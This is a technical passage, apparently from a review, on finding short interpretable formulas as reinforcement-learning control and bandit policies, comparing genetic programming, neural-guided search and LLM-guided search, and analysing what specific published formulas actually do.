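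A numerically parameterised policy trained with the same free use of the simulator would be a closer parallel to the bandit experiment. *Cross-Entropy Optimization of Control Policies with Adaptive Basis Functions* (Buşoniu, Ernst and colleagues, 2011) had already presented one. The policy covers the state space with a few overlapping regions and assigns an action to each. A program adjusts the regions' positions, shapes and actions in simulation, much as the estimation-of-distribution algorithm fitted the bandit weights.

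Buşoniu and colleagues reported good policies for both the bicycle and HIV treatment. Maes and colleagues didn't include this method in their experiment, although Ernst worked on both papers. The experiment therefore can't separate the performance lost by using a short formula from the effect of a different way of learning.

### What the sixth symbol added

The four searches on each task give some direct evidence about the cost of a length limit.

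| Task | Five symbols, no lookahead | Six symbols, no lookahead | Five symbols, lookahead | Six symbols, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Point | 4.827 | 5.642 | 5.642 | 5.642 |
| Left or Right | 64.04 | 64.28 | 64.27 | 64.32 |
| Car on the Hill | 0.101 | 0.174 | 0.248 | 0.282 |
| Acrobot | 0.000127 | 0.000238 | 0.000127 | 0.0157 |
| Bicycle balancing | −0.00107 | −0.00036 | 0 | 0 |
| HIV treatment | 5.232 million | 5.217 million | 3.744 billion | 3.744 billion |

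On Left or Right, the extra symbol allowed a more precise constant. The best policies send the point left when it is close to the left end and right otherwise. The five-symbol formula without lookahead switches direction at 2, and the six-symbol one at √5 (about 2.24). The formula that scored 64.32 switches at √7 (about 2.65). It came from the search with lookahead but uses no simulated values, so the search without lookahead could have found it too. The difference between 64.28 and 64.32 therefore doesn't show that lookahead helps, and may be due to chance.

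On the acrobot, the best formula of up to five symbols was the constant 1, with or without lookahead, which means acting at random. This contradicts Maes and colleagues' statement that all their formulas beat the random policy. With lookahead, allowing a sixth symbol raised the score more than a hundredfold.

The five-symbol limit may not be the only reason for the failure. With lookahead, the search had only about 23 trials per candidate, and random actions almost never reach the goal, so the search could easily have missed a good five-symbol formula.

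### Two drugs in five symbols

Without lookahead, the HIV formulas failed almost completely. The reward in this task depends mainly on the number of immune cells that attack infected cells. A score of 5.2 million corresponds to an average of a little over 100 of these immune cells per millilitre, compared with about 353,000 in the model's healthy state. The best formula with lookahead averaged about 75,000, weighting later decisions less.

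Maes and colleagues explained that five symbols seemed too few to combine information about the patient with both drug variables. Their best five-symbol formula, (T₁* − T₂) × ε₁, includes ε₁, the variable for the first drug, but leaves out the variable for the second. The policy therefore prescribes the first drug when T₁*, the number of infected cells of one type, exceeds T₂, the number of healthy cells of another type, and gives the second drug at random.

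Five symbols can hold both drugs and one measurement, as in ε₁ + ε₂ × E, where E is the number of immune cells. But E is always positive, so this formula prescribes both drugs to every patient. To change the prescription as the patient's condition changes, a formula usually has to compare two measurements, or one measurement with a constant. With the two drugs, that makes four quantities, which need three operators to join them, for a total of seven symbols.

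A limit of six symbols was therefore still one too few, and the best six-symbol formula also contains only the first drug. It scored slightly lower than the five-symbol one, although the longer search also allowed every five-symbol formula, so that search must have missed a slightly better candidate.

With lookahead, a formula doesn't need to include the drugs, because they affect the score through the simulated cell counts. A five-symbol formula was enough, and a sixth symbol added nothing.

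### What the six tasks can show about brevity

Maes and colleagues concluded that many complex control problems have simple, high-performing policies. Their results support this for small problems, at least when a simulator is available. For HIV treatment, though, the policy consists of the short formula and a simulator with six differential equations. Someone must build that simulator, and it must match the patient.

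Maes and colleagues also saw the lead of fitted Q iteration as an example of a general conflict between performance and readability. The experiment can't show how much of that lead comes from the length limit, because the search may have missed better formulas of the same length, and they reported one result per search, without margins of error. They didn't try formulas of seven symbols, so it isn't clear where the gains on the car and the acrobot would have stopped.

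The length limit would matter more on larger problems. A formula with n variables and constants needs n − 1 binary operators to join them, so it has at least 2n − 1 symbols. A six-symbol limit therefore allows at most three variables and constants in total. Without lookahead, one of these must describe the action, which leaves two for everything else.

That was enough for Linear Point, which has only two state variables. A policy that used ten variables would need at least 19 symbols, and a program couldn't list all the candidates of that length. Scoring every action is also impossible when an action can be any number in a range.

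## Later methods for finding policy formulas

The 2012 searches stopped at six or seven symbols because they listed every formula before testing any, and each further symbol makes the list about 16 times longer. Many control tasks need more symbols than that. In the cart-pole task, a standard benchmark, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, obtained the policy

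push = 6.98θ + 2ω + x + 0.94v

where θ is the pole's angle, ω its angular velocity, x the cart's position and v its velocity. This formula has 13 symbols. A grammar the size of the bandit grammar has more than 700 trillion formulas of that length. If merging duplicates shortened the list 340-fold, as it did for bandits, about two trillion candidates would remain. The largest Liège search had 1.2 million.

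Later researchers stopped listing every candidate formula in advance. Their programs build formulas during the search and use the results so far to decide what to build next. This makes longer formulas possible, but the search may miss a good formula.

Most later methods also changed what the formula computes. The cart-pole formula now gives the push itself, which can be any value within a range, instead of scoring a list of actions. A task with several controls, such as the joints of a walking robot, needs one formula for each control. The formula's values now matter as well as their order, because doubling the formula doubles the push until it reaches the limit.

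### Genetic programming on a learned simulator

The Liège searches needed a simulator that they could run millions of times. Operators of gas or wind turbines rarely have one, and they can't let a program try out bad policies on the turbine. They do have records of how the machine has run. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, started from such records:

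1. The program trains neural networks to predict how each state variable will change after an action. Together, these networks serve as a simulator.
2. It creates a population of random formulas, 1,000 of them for the cart-pole.
3. It runs each formula in the learned simulator from a fixed set of starting states and computes the average return.
4. It builds the next generation. About 45% of the new formulas come from crossover, which swaps branches between the trees of two successful formulas. Another 30% are new random formulas. The rest are unchanged survivors, simplified copies, and copies with slightly different constants.
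5. After 1,000 generations, it returns the best formula it has found at each level of complexity.

For example, crossover can swap the branches 2ω and v in the formulas θ + 2ω and 3x − v, which gives θ + v and 3x − 2ω. To choose each parent, the program draws three formulas at random and takes the best.

One cart-pole run simulated about a million formulas from 1,000 starting states for 100 steps each, roughly 100 billion steps in total. The recorded data contained only 10,000 steps, all from random pushes.

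Hein and colleagues measured a formula's complexity by adding up weights for its parts. Each variable, constant, sum or product counts as 1, each division as 2, each absolute value as 4 and each if-condition as 5. Engineers can change the weights to reflect what they find easy to read. The cart-pole formula above has only sums and products, so its complexity equals its length. The neural network that Hein and colleagues trained for comparison would have a complexity of 2,471 if it were written out as a formula.

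Some tasks needed only a very short formula. In the mountain-car task, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb a hill. The one-symbol formula "push = velocity" always got the car to the top, because pushing in the direction of motion adds energy, though longer formulas got it there sooner.

### When the simulator is wrong

A policy trained on a learned simulator may exploit the simulator's errors. In 2020, Hein and colleagues compared several methods on the cart-pole, using the same 10,000 recorded steps. The table gives each method's penalty, so lower is better.

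| Method | Penalty in the learned simulator | Penalty on the true task |
|---|---|---|
| Planning every push with the learned simulator | 1.25 | 4.20 |
| Neural network policy | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Genetic programming, best formulas of any length | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| The 13-symbol formula | 2.00 | 2.73 |
| Linear controller from classical control theory | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| Hand-tuned PID controller | 2.03 | 3.04 |

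Of these methods, the planner did by far the best in the learned simulator and the worst on the true task. A short formula has fewer ways to fit the simulator's mistakes, but on the true task the formulas did only slightly better than the neural network, whose penalty was about 4% higher.

Classical controllers are also short formulas. A PID controller adds terms for the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Hein and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 industrial controllers in which 97% of the regulatory ones had this form. The classical linear controller weights the same four variables as the 13-symbol formula, and in both, the weight on the angle is three to four times the weight on the angular velocity. Genetic programming thus found a formula close to what an engineer would have designed, without an engineer's equations.

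Hein and colleagues also built a real cart-pole from cheap parts, including an ultrasonic distance sensor. A person drove the cart with a game pad for about 17,000 recorded steps. Because the sensors were noisy, a formula could use measurements from the last ten steps, which gave it 50 inputs. One result was

push = 25θ − θ₉ / (0.65 + ω₈) + x₇ + v₁

where the small numbers count how many steps ago the sensor took the measurement. This formula also has 13 symbols. Hein and colleagues reported that their first attempt already balanced the pole, but they published a video of it and no performance figures. The formula divides by zero if the angular velocity eight steps ago was −0.65. Such a fast fall may never occur, but an engineer can see the problem on paper and check.

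The hardest test in 2017 was the industrial benchmark, a simulated plant with noise, delayed effects and hidden variables. The policy takes six measurements from each of 30 time steps, 180 inputs in all, and adjusts three controls. Hein and colleagues published policies with a total complexity of 21 to 29 across the three controls. On the true benchmark, formulas with a complexity of 11 or more did better than a neural network with a complexity of 43,617.

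Ten independent runs also produced similar formulas. For one control, called shift, the formula always combined the control's own value from two to four steps earlier with the load on the plant. This agreement suggests that the pattern comes from the task rather than from luck in one search, although all ten runs used the same learned simulator, so its errors could have affected all of them.

### Copying a neural network

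Instead of searching for a good policy directly, a program can train a neural network and then look for a formula that copies it. Hein and colleagues tried this as a comparison:

1. They trained a neural network policy on the learned simulator.
2. They let it act in the simulator and recorded 70,000 to 100,000 states, each with the action that the network took.
3. They used genetic programming to find formulas whose outputs came closest to the recorded actions.

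Step 3 is ordinary symbolic regression. Checking each candidate takes little computation because the program doesn't simulate anything, so Hein and colleagues could use populations up to ten times as large as in the direct search. On the mountain car, the copies performed almost as well as the formulas from direct search. On the cart-pole they were clearly worse at almost every level of complexity, and on the industrial benchmark they failed completely.

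One reason is that copying rewards a formula for matching the network's actions, not for doing the task well, which *S-REINFORCE* (2023) calls an objective mismatch. Suppose a network drives the mountain car well, and a formula takes the same action in 99% of the recorded states but always reverses the engine slightly too late. Its average error is tiny, yet the car may never gather enough speed. The errors also add up, because once the formula has acted differently from the network, the car reaches states that the network never visited, where the recorded data has no examples of what to do.

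Collecting new data could reduce the second problem, since a program can record which actions the network would choose in the states that the formula reaches. *S-REINFORCE* describes another approach, which fits the formula while the network is still learning, so the data come from a changing policy rather than one fixed set of recordings.

### Does the formula describe the network?

A formula that copies a network can replace the network as the policy, in which case it only has to perform well. If the network stays in use and people read the formula as an explanation of it, then the formula's fidelity matters, meaning how closely its actions match the network's.

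Researchers seldom report fidelity, or how closely a formula matches the actions of the network it copies. Hein and colleagues did for the mountain car, where actions range from −1 to 1 and the best copies had a median error of 0.028. If this is a mean squared error, the formula's action typically differed from the network's by about 0.17. The formulas still performed similarly to the network, but a person who used one to predict the network's exact push would often be noticeably wrong.

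*Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents DiffSES, a method that extracts a formula from a neural network that plays video games. From the same starting state, the formula and the network followed different trajectories, and in some games the formula scored higher because it did not match the network accurately. In Pong, for instance, the racket should go where the ball is heading. A short formula can express this rule, while the network only approximated it with many weights.

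A high score therefore can't show that a formula explains a network. A more useful measure would be the share of states, sampled from actual use, in which the formula and the network take nearly the same action. Even with 99% agreement, the formula wouldn't show what the network does in the other 1% of states, which may include the dangerous ones.

### A formula from a value function

Kubalík, Alibekov and Babuška (2017), in *Optimal control via reinforcement learning with symbolic policy approximation*, began with a value function, which estimates the best possible return from each state. Unlike the Siemens group, they assumed that the system's behaviour was already known. They worked as follows:

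1. They covered the state space with a regular grid and chose a short list of allowed actions.
2. For each grid point, the program tried every action and added the reward to the discounted value of the next state. It stored the highest total as the point's new value, and repeated this until the values settled.
3. They used genetic programming to build a smooth equation for the policy, based on this value function.

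Between grid points, the program interpolates, giving nearby points more weight.

A policy can also use the value function without a formula. The controller can try every allowed action in a simulator at each step and take the best, or it can store the best action for each grid point and interpolate between them. Kubalík and colleagues found that both approaches gave jerky control and left the system slightly off its target. They tested their method on a simulated one-joint robot arm that had to reach set positions against gravity. The formula performed at least as well as the numerical policy and moved the arm much more smoothly.

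A perfectly faithful formula was undesirable in this case because it would have reproduced the jerkiness, which was a flaw caused by the grid and the short list of actions.

The grid limits the method to small systems. With 21 points per state variable, a grid has 441 points for two variables, about 194,000 for four and about 86 million for six. Kubalík and colleagues considered their way of computing the value function impractical for more than four state variables.

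### A network that writes formulas

Genetic programming changes existing formulas at random and keeps the good ones. *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (Landajuela and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that learns which symbols to write. It uses a recurrent neural network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and takes the earlier items into account:

1. The network gives every symbol in the grammar a probability, and the program draws one. It repeats this until the formula is complete. To write 2θ + ω, for example, it would draw a plus sign, a multiplication sign, 2, θ and ω.
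2. The program uses the formula as a policy in a simulator and records its average return.
3. After a batch of formulas, the program selects those with the highest returns and adjusts the network to make their symbols more likely.
4. It draws a new batch from the adjusted network.

Landajuela and colleagues trained the network only on the best formulas it generated, because a search needs just one excellent formula and the quality of the rest doesn't matter. Ordinary training would instead raise the average return of all the formulas. The outer bandit in the Liège search was also designed to find one excellent formula.

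This is a direct search, since each formula's score comes from its own performance. The neural network only writes the formulas and isn't used when the policy runs. For tasks with several controls, the method also needs an ordinary neural network policy that already works. It searches for a formula for one control while this policy network operates the others. It then keeps that formula unchanged and moves on to the next control, until formulas have replaced the whole policy network. A poor policy network could limit the result, because the first formula has to work well alongside it.

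The method also needs a lot of simulation because it must run a formula for whole episodes to give the writing network a single score. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression*, say it needs hundreds of times as many simulated steps as conventional reinforcement learning.

### Formulas that train like networks

Guo and colleagues wanted to adjust a formula with gradients, the method that makes neural networks quick to train. A gradient shows in which direction to change each number to improve the result. Formulas normally have no gradient for their structure, because a plus sign can't turn into a sine by small steps. Guo and colleagues therefore started from one huge formula and removed parts of it:

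1. They built a network whose units are operators such as multiplication, division, sine and logarithm. Weighted sums connect the units, and every layer also receives the original state.
2. A second neural network learns to estimate the return of each action. The program changes the weights in the direction that raises this estimate.
3. Each connection has a probability of staying in the formula. At every training step, the program switches connections on or off at random according to these probabilities.
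4. A penalty on the sum of the probabilities gradually pushes most of them down, so that fewer and fewer connections remain.
5. At the end, the program deletes the unused connections and simplifies what is left.

Switching a connection on or off has no gradient either, so the program uses a smooth approximation of the switch when it computes the changes. Guo and colleagues report that the method needs thousands of times fewer simulated steps than Landajuela and colleagues' method, and no existing policy to start from.

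The table compares scores on eight tasks, where higher is better. The symbol counts cover the formulas for all controls together and treat each number as one constant.

| Task | Controls | Symbols, Guo and colleagues | Score of formulas copied from a network | Score, Landajuela and colleagues | Score, Guo and colleagues | Best of seven neural methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | 7 | 212 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
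| Mountain car | 1 | 10 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 14 | −1,207 | −155 | −152 | −145 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 1 | 30 | 637 | 9,150 | 9,360 | 9,360 |
| Pendulum swing-up on a cart | 1 | 26 | −19 | 892 | 890 | 893 |
| Lunar lander | 2 | 56 | 56 | 261 | 284 | 277 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3 | 131 | 47 | 2,122 | 2,442 | 2,744 |
| Bipedal walker | 4 | 98 | −111 | 312 | 309 | 314 |

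Copying a network failed on seven of the eight tasks, which agrees with what Hein and colleagues found. The exception was again the mountain car.

Both direct methods came close to the neural networks on most tasks. The last column favours the networks because it gives the best score among seven neural methods for each task. By average rank, the formulas from Guo and colleagues came behind two of them and ahead of the other five. The clearest loss was on the hopper, where the score was 11% below that of the best network.

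The formulas are much longer than those from Liège. One of the three for the hopper has 61 symbols, including two exponentials of products. Someone with a calculator could still work out the robot's next action, but it would be hard to see how changing one input would affect that action.

There is also a hidden difficulty in working out the action. Division causes trouble during training when the denominator is close to zero, so Guo and colleagues replaced it with a protected version that returns 0 unless the denominator is above a small positive limit. One formula for the bipedal walker is

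−0.28 + (−3.32s₁₂ + 5.64s₃ + 0.29s₂₂ − 2.46) / (3.26s₂₃ − 1.45)

where each s is one of the walker's inputs. If s₂₃ is 0.3 and the other three inputs are 0, ordinary arithmetic gives about 4.9. But the denominator is negative, so protected division returns 0 and the result is −0.28. The robot would move its joint in the opposite direction. If the finished policy keeps this rule, readers need to know it, and the printed formula doesn't include it.

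Guo and colleagues also extended their method to families of related tasks. After a few attempts at a new task, neural networks choose the structure and constants of a formula for it. People can read the resulting formulas but not the networks that choose them.

### Formulas with memory

All the formulas so far, except those with delayed measurements, depend only on the current state. This is not enough when the policy can't observe everything. For example, a single photograph of a swing doesn't show which way it is moving.

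de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024), in *Discovering Dynamic Symbolic Policies with Genetic Programming*, gave their policies a memory, which consists of a few numbers that change over time. One formula computes the action from these numbers, and further formulas determine how fast each number changes. The search works like this:

1. The program creates random policies, each with one formula for every control and one for every memory variable.
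2. It simulates each policy together with the system on 32 trajectories, with random starting conditions and noise.
3. It scores the result and subtracts a penalty for every symbol.
4. It breeds new policies from the best ones. Crossover only combines formulas that have the same role, such as two formulas for the first memory variable.

One test used the acrobot, the two-part pendulum from the Liège experiments, with a motor that can apply any force within a limit. The policy could see the angles of both parts but not their velocities. No formula without memory solved the task. The best policy with memory was

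- force = 1.87m₁ + cos(m₂)
- rate of change of m₁ = 2.06θ₁
- rate of change of m₂ = θ₁ − 2.68

where m₁ and m₂ are the memory variables and θ₁ is the angle of the upper part. The three formulas have only 12 symbols in total. The variable m₁ accumulates the angle over time. If θ₁ averages about zero, m₂ falls steadily and cos(m₂) repeats about every 2.3 seconds, so part of the policy is a regular rhythm that the pendulum's own movement speeds up or slows down.

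In another test, the policy had to move a weight on a frictionless spring to a target. When the policy could see only the weight's position, the best formula without memory ignored the position and applied a constant force that depended on the target. This makes sense because a force that depends only on position acts like another spring and can't take energy out of the movement. To brake the weight, the policy needs its velocity, which a policy with memory can estimate from changes in position.

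de Vries and colleagues ran seven such experiments, each with 20 independent searches. The best policy with memory beat the best one without it in all seven, and in three it also beat a neural policy with memory. The searches were less reliable than training the neural policy, however. When the strength and friction of the spring varied, some searches ended with policies worse than any formula without memory. In the hardest test, a chemical reactor, the neural policy was still improving when its training ended, so its defeat there partly reflects the limited training time.

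Memory makes a policy harder to read even when the formulas are short. To work out the acrobot's next action, a person has to know m₁ and m₂ as well as the current angles. The values of m₁ and m₂ depend on everything that has happened since the start, although a computer can display them while the policy runs.

### Language models as authors of policies

A language model trained on program code can also write candidate policies. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, used one to search for short Python programs:

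1. A person describes the task, writes a function that scores a policy in simulation, and supplies a simple first program.
2. The search puts two of the best programs so far into a prompt and asks the language model for an improved version.
3. It runs the new program in the simulator, discards it if it crashes or does badly, and otherwise stores it with its score.
4. It repeats this with ten separate collections of programs. From time to time, it empties the weaker collections and restarts them with the best programs from the others.

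The language model replaces crossover and mutation, and it isn't trained during the search. No one has to define a grammar or a maximum length. Because the model was trained on a lot of human code, its programs usually run and tend to be short, though neither is guaranteed. The model also has to produce suitable constants, which a numerical optimiser would do better.

Bosio and Mueller used an open model with 15 billion parameters on a single graphics card. A search generated about 10,000 programs and took about ten hours. Language models have become much better at writing code since then, so these figures are a poor guide to how much computing such a search needs today.

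One task was to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The best program has two cases:

- within 0.5 radians of upright, apply a torque of −5θ − 0.9ω
- otherwise, apply full torque in the direction of movement

Here θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. The second case is the mountain-car rule "push = velocity" again, though a completely different kind of search found it. The program fails if the pendulum starts out hanging straight down and perfectly still, because ω and therefore the torque are zero, and the pendulum never moves.

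Even experts can misread a program of a few lines. When Bosio and Mueller restated theirs as an equation, they wrote 5θ − 0.9ω for the first case, but left out that the code's first line reverses the sign of the angle. Under their own equation of motion, a controller using the published equation would push a leaning pendulum further over.

The other task was to use a cup to catch a ball on a string. Three of the best program's ten conditions could never be true because the cup and the ball could not move that far. Bosio and Mueller removed the useless parts by hand. When they watched the policy fail, they also saw that the ball often hit the side of the cup, so they added two lines that lower the cup when the ball swings above it. In 10,000 test episodes, the changed program missed the ball much less often. This is good evidence that people can improve a policy written as code, though Bosio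 and Mueller had designed the search themselves. They also shaped the reward by trial and error in both tasks, so the search was less automatic than it seems from the steps.

### Many inputs and many actions

Problems with more inputs don't always need longer formulas. A weighted sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a constant, takes 4n − 1 symbols: n variables, n constants, n multiplications and n − 1 additions. The bipedal walker has 24 inputs and four controls, so four such sums would take 380 symbols. The policy that Guo and colleagues found had 98 symbols and used only ten of the inputs. On the industrial benchmark, which has 180 inputs, Hein and colleagues needed fewer than 30 symbols.

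A formula's length therefore depends mainly on how many inputs a good policy needs, and much less on how many are available. Extra inputs still make the search harder, because the program must identify which ones matter.

A single pixel means little, so a useful formula for images would have to combine thousands of them. The formulas in *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* instead use objects in the image, such as the ball and the racket in Pong. This keeps them short, but a reader has to trust the program that finds the objects.

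When each formula gives one action directly, adding controls means adding formulas. Index functions avoid this because the same formula can score any number of actions, so they suit scheduling, where a machine may have hundreds of jobs waiting.

Suppose a single machine has three jobs. Job A takes one hour, job B four and job C two. Job A costs €1 for every hour until it is finished, job B €8 and job C €3. The three-symbol formula w/p, the hourly cost divided by the processing time, gives A a score of 1, B a score of 2 and C a score of 1.5. The machine starts with the highest score, so it does B, then C, then A. The jobs finish after four, six and seven hours, for a total cost of €57. Doing the shortest job first would cost €66.

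This formula is optimal for a single machine when all the jobs are available from the start. If two neighbouring jobs swap places, no other job finishes earlier or later. Putting job 1 before job 2 delays job 2 by p₁ hours, which adds w₂ × p₁ to the weighted sum of finishing times, and the opposite order adds w₁ × p₂. Job 1 should therefore go first whenever w₁/p₁ is larger than w₂/p₂. The formula has three symbols however many jobs there are.

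The argument no longer holds when jobs keep arriving and have to pass through several machines, because finishing one job early may only move it into a longer queue at another machine. For these problems, researchers use genetic programming to search for priority formulas, as Hildebrandt and Branke did in 2014 and Tian, Mei and Zhang did in 2026.

In these problems, formulas get longer as more things affect a job's priority, such as its deadline or the queue at its next machine. They can also miss relationships between jobs. If two jobs need the same tool, it may be best to do them one after the other, but a formula that scores each job separately can't account for this unless someone adds a variable for it.

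## What the formulas reveal about how a policy decides

The Liège formulas are short enough to analyze one at a time. Maes and colleagues interpreted some of them, usually in a sentence or two, and did not comment on the others. A reader can learn a good deal more about the formulas by using algebra, a few numerical examples and the published equations of each task.

### A bonus that shrinks but never grows

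The best formula for 1,000 plays was r_k + 3/(t_k + 2). Maes and colleagues read it as a relative of UCB1 because it adds an optimistic bonus to an arm's average reward, r_k, and the bonus shrinks as the arm's play count, t_k, grows. They said the same of the 100-play formula, r_k + 1/(t_k + 1/2). They had already noted in 2011 that the bonus in such formulas differs from UCB1's in two ways. It shrinks in proportion to 1/t_k instead of 1/√t_k, and it doesn't grow with the total number of plays, t.

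The table shows how much these differences matter. The UCB1 column uses C = 0.187, the constant fitted for 1,000 plays, and assumes the player has made 500 plays in total.

| Plays of the arm | 3/(t_k + 2) | 1/(t_k + 1/2) | UCB1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

For an arm with only a few plays, the 1,000-play formula and fitted UCB1 give almost the same bonus. As plays accumulate, the formula's bonus shrinks much faster, so its choices depend mainly on the arm's average sooner. If an arm trails a well-tested rival by 0.3, the 1,000-play formula stops choosing it after about eight plays and the 100-play formula after about three.

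### Abandoning the best arm for good

Neither formula contains t, so an arm's score stays the same while the policy isn't playing that arm. The policy returns to it only if the other arm's score falls below its own.

Suppose the best arm has an average reward of 0.9 but fails on each of its first four plays. Its score under the 1,000-play formula is then 0.5. Its rival, with an average reward of 0.6, has succeeded on 60 of 100 plays and has a score of 0.63. The policy will return to the best arm only if the rival's score falls to 0.5. The chance of that is about 1 in 38,000, however long the game lasts, so the policy will almost certainly keep playing the worse arm.

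UCB1 always returns to an idle arm eventually, because ln t grows without limit and raises that arm's margin. With C = 2 it would play the best arm again immediately, but with the fitted constant it would return only after about 3,750 plays if the rival's average stayed at 0.6. In a game of 1,000 plays, fitted UCB1 would therefore stay stuck, as the formula does. That may be why the search could leave t out of the formula with so little loss of performance, although Maes and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

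A policy can return to an arm even when that arm's score is frozen. The 2011 formula max(r_k, C) also lacks t, but it gives every arm whose average is below C the same score, C. Suppose two arms have expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, C is 0.75, and the better arm fails on its first play while the other succeeds. The policy stays with the worse arm until that arm's average drops below 0.75. Both arms then score 0.75, and the policy chooses between them at random, so it can play the better arm again. With C = 0.5, the worse arm's average would usually stay above C, and the policy might never return to the better arm.

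### A threshold instead of a bonus

For ten plays, the search returned √t_k × (r_k − 1/2), which works quite differently from UCB1. The table compares this formula with the 1,000-play formula for arms with different records.

| Arm's record | √t_k × (r_k − 1/2) | r_k + 3/(t_k + 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wins in 4 plays | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 win in 1 play | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 wins in 4 plays | 0.50 | 1.25 |
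| 0 wins in 1 play | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 wins in 4 plays | −1.00 | 0.50 |

In Maes and colleagues' explanation of the pattern, more plays raise an arm's score when its average is above 1/2, so the policy keeps playing arms that have done well over many plays. Below 1/2 the score is negative, which they described as killing bad arms. Between two bad arms with equal averages, the policy takes the one with fewer plays.

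A discarded arm returns when the other one does badly enough, so "killing" is a little too strong. Suppose arm A wins its first play and arm B loses its first. B's score is −0.5, and the policy plays A. If A then loses three times in a row, its score is also −0.5. After a fourth loss it is −0.67, so the policy goes back to B.

The formula also has a statistical meaning that Maes and colleagues didn't mention. Twice the score is the number of standard errors by which an arm's record exceeds the expected record of a fair coin. The policy therefore plays the arm with the strongest evidence of paying more than half the time, which may not be the arm that pays best. An arm with 60 wins in 100 plays scores 1.0, while one with 7 wins in 10 scores only 0.63. A ten-play game is too short for this to do much harm, but in a long game the policy can settle on any arm that pays more than half the time,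 which explains its poor results over 1,000 plays.

Maes and colleagues called the finding amazing because it suggested that optimism may not suit short games at all. The second-best formula for ten plays, |r_k − 1/(t_k + t)|, gives them some support. If an arm has won at least once, its average reward is larger than 1/(t_k + t), so the formula subtracts a penalty from the average, the opposite of an optimistic bonus. If an arm has never won, the absolute value turns the penalty into a small positive score. After nine plays, an arm with no wins in one play scores 0.10 and an arm with one win in eight scores 0.07, so the policy returns to the arm it has tried only once. With two wins in eight, the second arm would score 0.19 and the policy would keep playing it.

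Still, fitted UCB1, which is optimistic, did almost as well over ten plays, so the evidence against optimism is weak. It shows that a policy can do without a bonus in a short game, but it doesn't show that a bonus makes a policy worse.

### Rewriting a formula to see what it does

The second-best formula for 1,000 plays was 1/t_k − 1/(r_k − 2). At first sight it seems to subtract something that depends on the reward. But r_k is never above 1, so r_k − 2 is always negative, and the formula equals

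1/t_k + 1/(2 − r_k)

Both terms are now positive. The first is a bonus that shrinks as an arm is played more, and the second rises with the average reward, from 0.5 for an arm that never gives a reward to 1 for one that always does. Both versions have seven symbols, so length gives no reason to prefer the clear one.

The rewritten form also shows that the policy explores longer when both arms have low averages, because the second term is steeper for high averages than for low ones. The gap between averages of 0.9 and 0.8 is worth 0.076 points, while the gap between 0.2 and 0.1 is worth only 0.029. When the better arm is already well tested, the policy therefore plays the worse one about 13 times before dropping it if the averages are 0.9 and 0.8, and about 34 times if they are 0.2 and 0.1.

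The second-best formula for 100 plays was r_k + min(1/t_k, ln 2). Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the minimum changes the score only when an arm has been played exactly once and 1/t_k is 1. After two or more plays, 1/t_k is at most 0.5, so the formula is identical to r_k + 1/t_k.

The choice of ln 2 has no deeper meaning, even though UCB1 also contains a logarithm. Any cap between 0.5 and 1 would affect the same play, and ln 2 is the only number in that range that can be written with two symbols in the grammar. Having a cap does seem to matter, because the best formula for 100 plays also gives an arm a bonus of about two thirds after its first play. The thresholds √5 and √7 in the control formulas probably have the same origin as ln 2.

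Rewriting can also show that two formulas nearly agree. For HIV treatment without lookahead, the six-symbol search returned 1/(ε₁ − T₂/T₁\*), where ε₁ is 0.7 if the patient takes the first drug and 0 otherwise. Comparing the formula's values with and without the drug shows that the policy prescribes it exactly when T₂ is below 70% of T₁\*. The five-symbol formula, (T₁\* − T₂) × ε₁, prescribes it when T₂ is below 100% of T₁\*. The two policies disagree only when T₂ is between 70% and 100% of T₁\*, which is consistent with their almost equal performance.

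### What algebra can prove about a control policy

For the sliding object, Maes and colleagues reduced the formula (−y − v) × a to a = −sign(y + v), which means pushing left when y + v is positive and right when it is negative. They called this rule extremely interpretable. Under the equations of motion, one step changes y + v by 0.1 × (v + a). As long as the object's speed is below 1, the push outweighs v, so every step moves y + v towards zero. Once y + v is close to zero, v is close to −y, and the next position is roughly 0.9y. The object then covers about a tenth of its remaining distance to the target at every step, so only about 12% of the distance is left after 20 steps. This holds from any starting point of this kind, including those nobody has simulated.

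Working through the algebra makes a bad policy just as easy to spot. With a limit of five symbols and no lookahead, the best formula for this task was |v − a|. If the object moves right at 0.3, pushing left scores 1.3 and pushing right scores 0.7, so the policy pushes left. It always pushes against the movement, and its choice doesn't depend on the position. An object at rest at y = 0.5 will therefore stay near 0.5 and earn about 0.75 per step forever, when it could earn almost 1 at the target.

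In the car task the flaw is harder to spot. The best formula without lookahead was u × (√7 − s), where u is the push and s the speed. It means "push forward unless the speed is above 2.65". In the equations that Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel published for this task, the valley is at position −0.5 and the goal is at position 1. A car at rest in the valley can't climb straight out, because its engine is too weak for the steepest part. Under this policy it rolls forward to about −0.09, rolls back to −0.5 and repeats the swing. A car reaches the goal only if it starts with enough speed or far enough up the slope behind it.

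With lookahead, the best formula was r − 1/max(p′, s′), where p′ and s′ are the next position and speed. For the same car at rest, a forward push gives a next speed of about 0.4 and a score of about −2.5. A backward push gives a position of −0.52 and a speed of −0.4. The larger value, −0.4, is negative, so the score becomes +2.5. The policy therefore starts by backing the car up the slope behind it to get a run-up. Few readers would guess this from the formula, though they could calculate it in a minute.

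### A medical reading of the HIV formula

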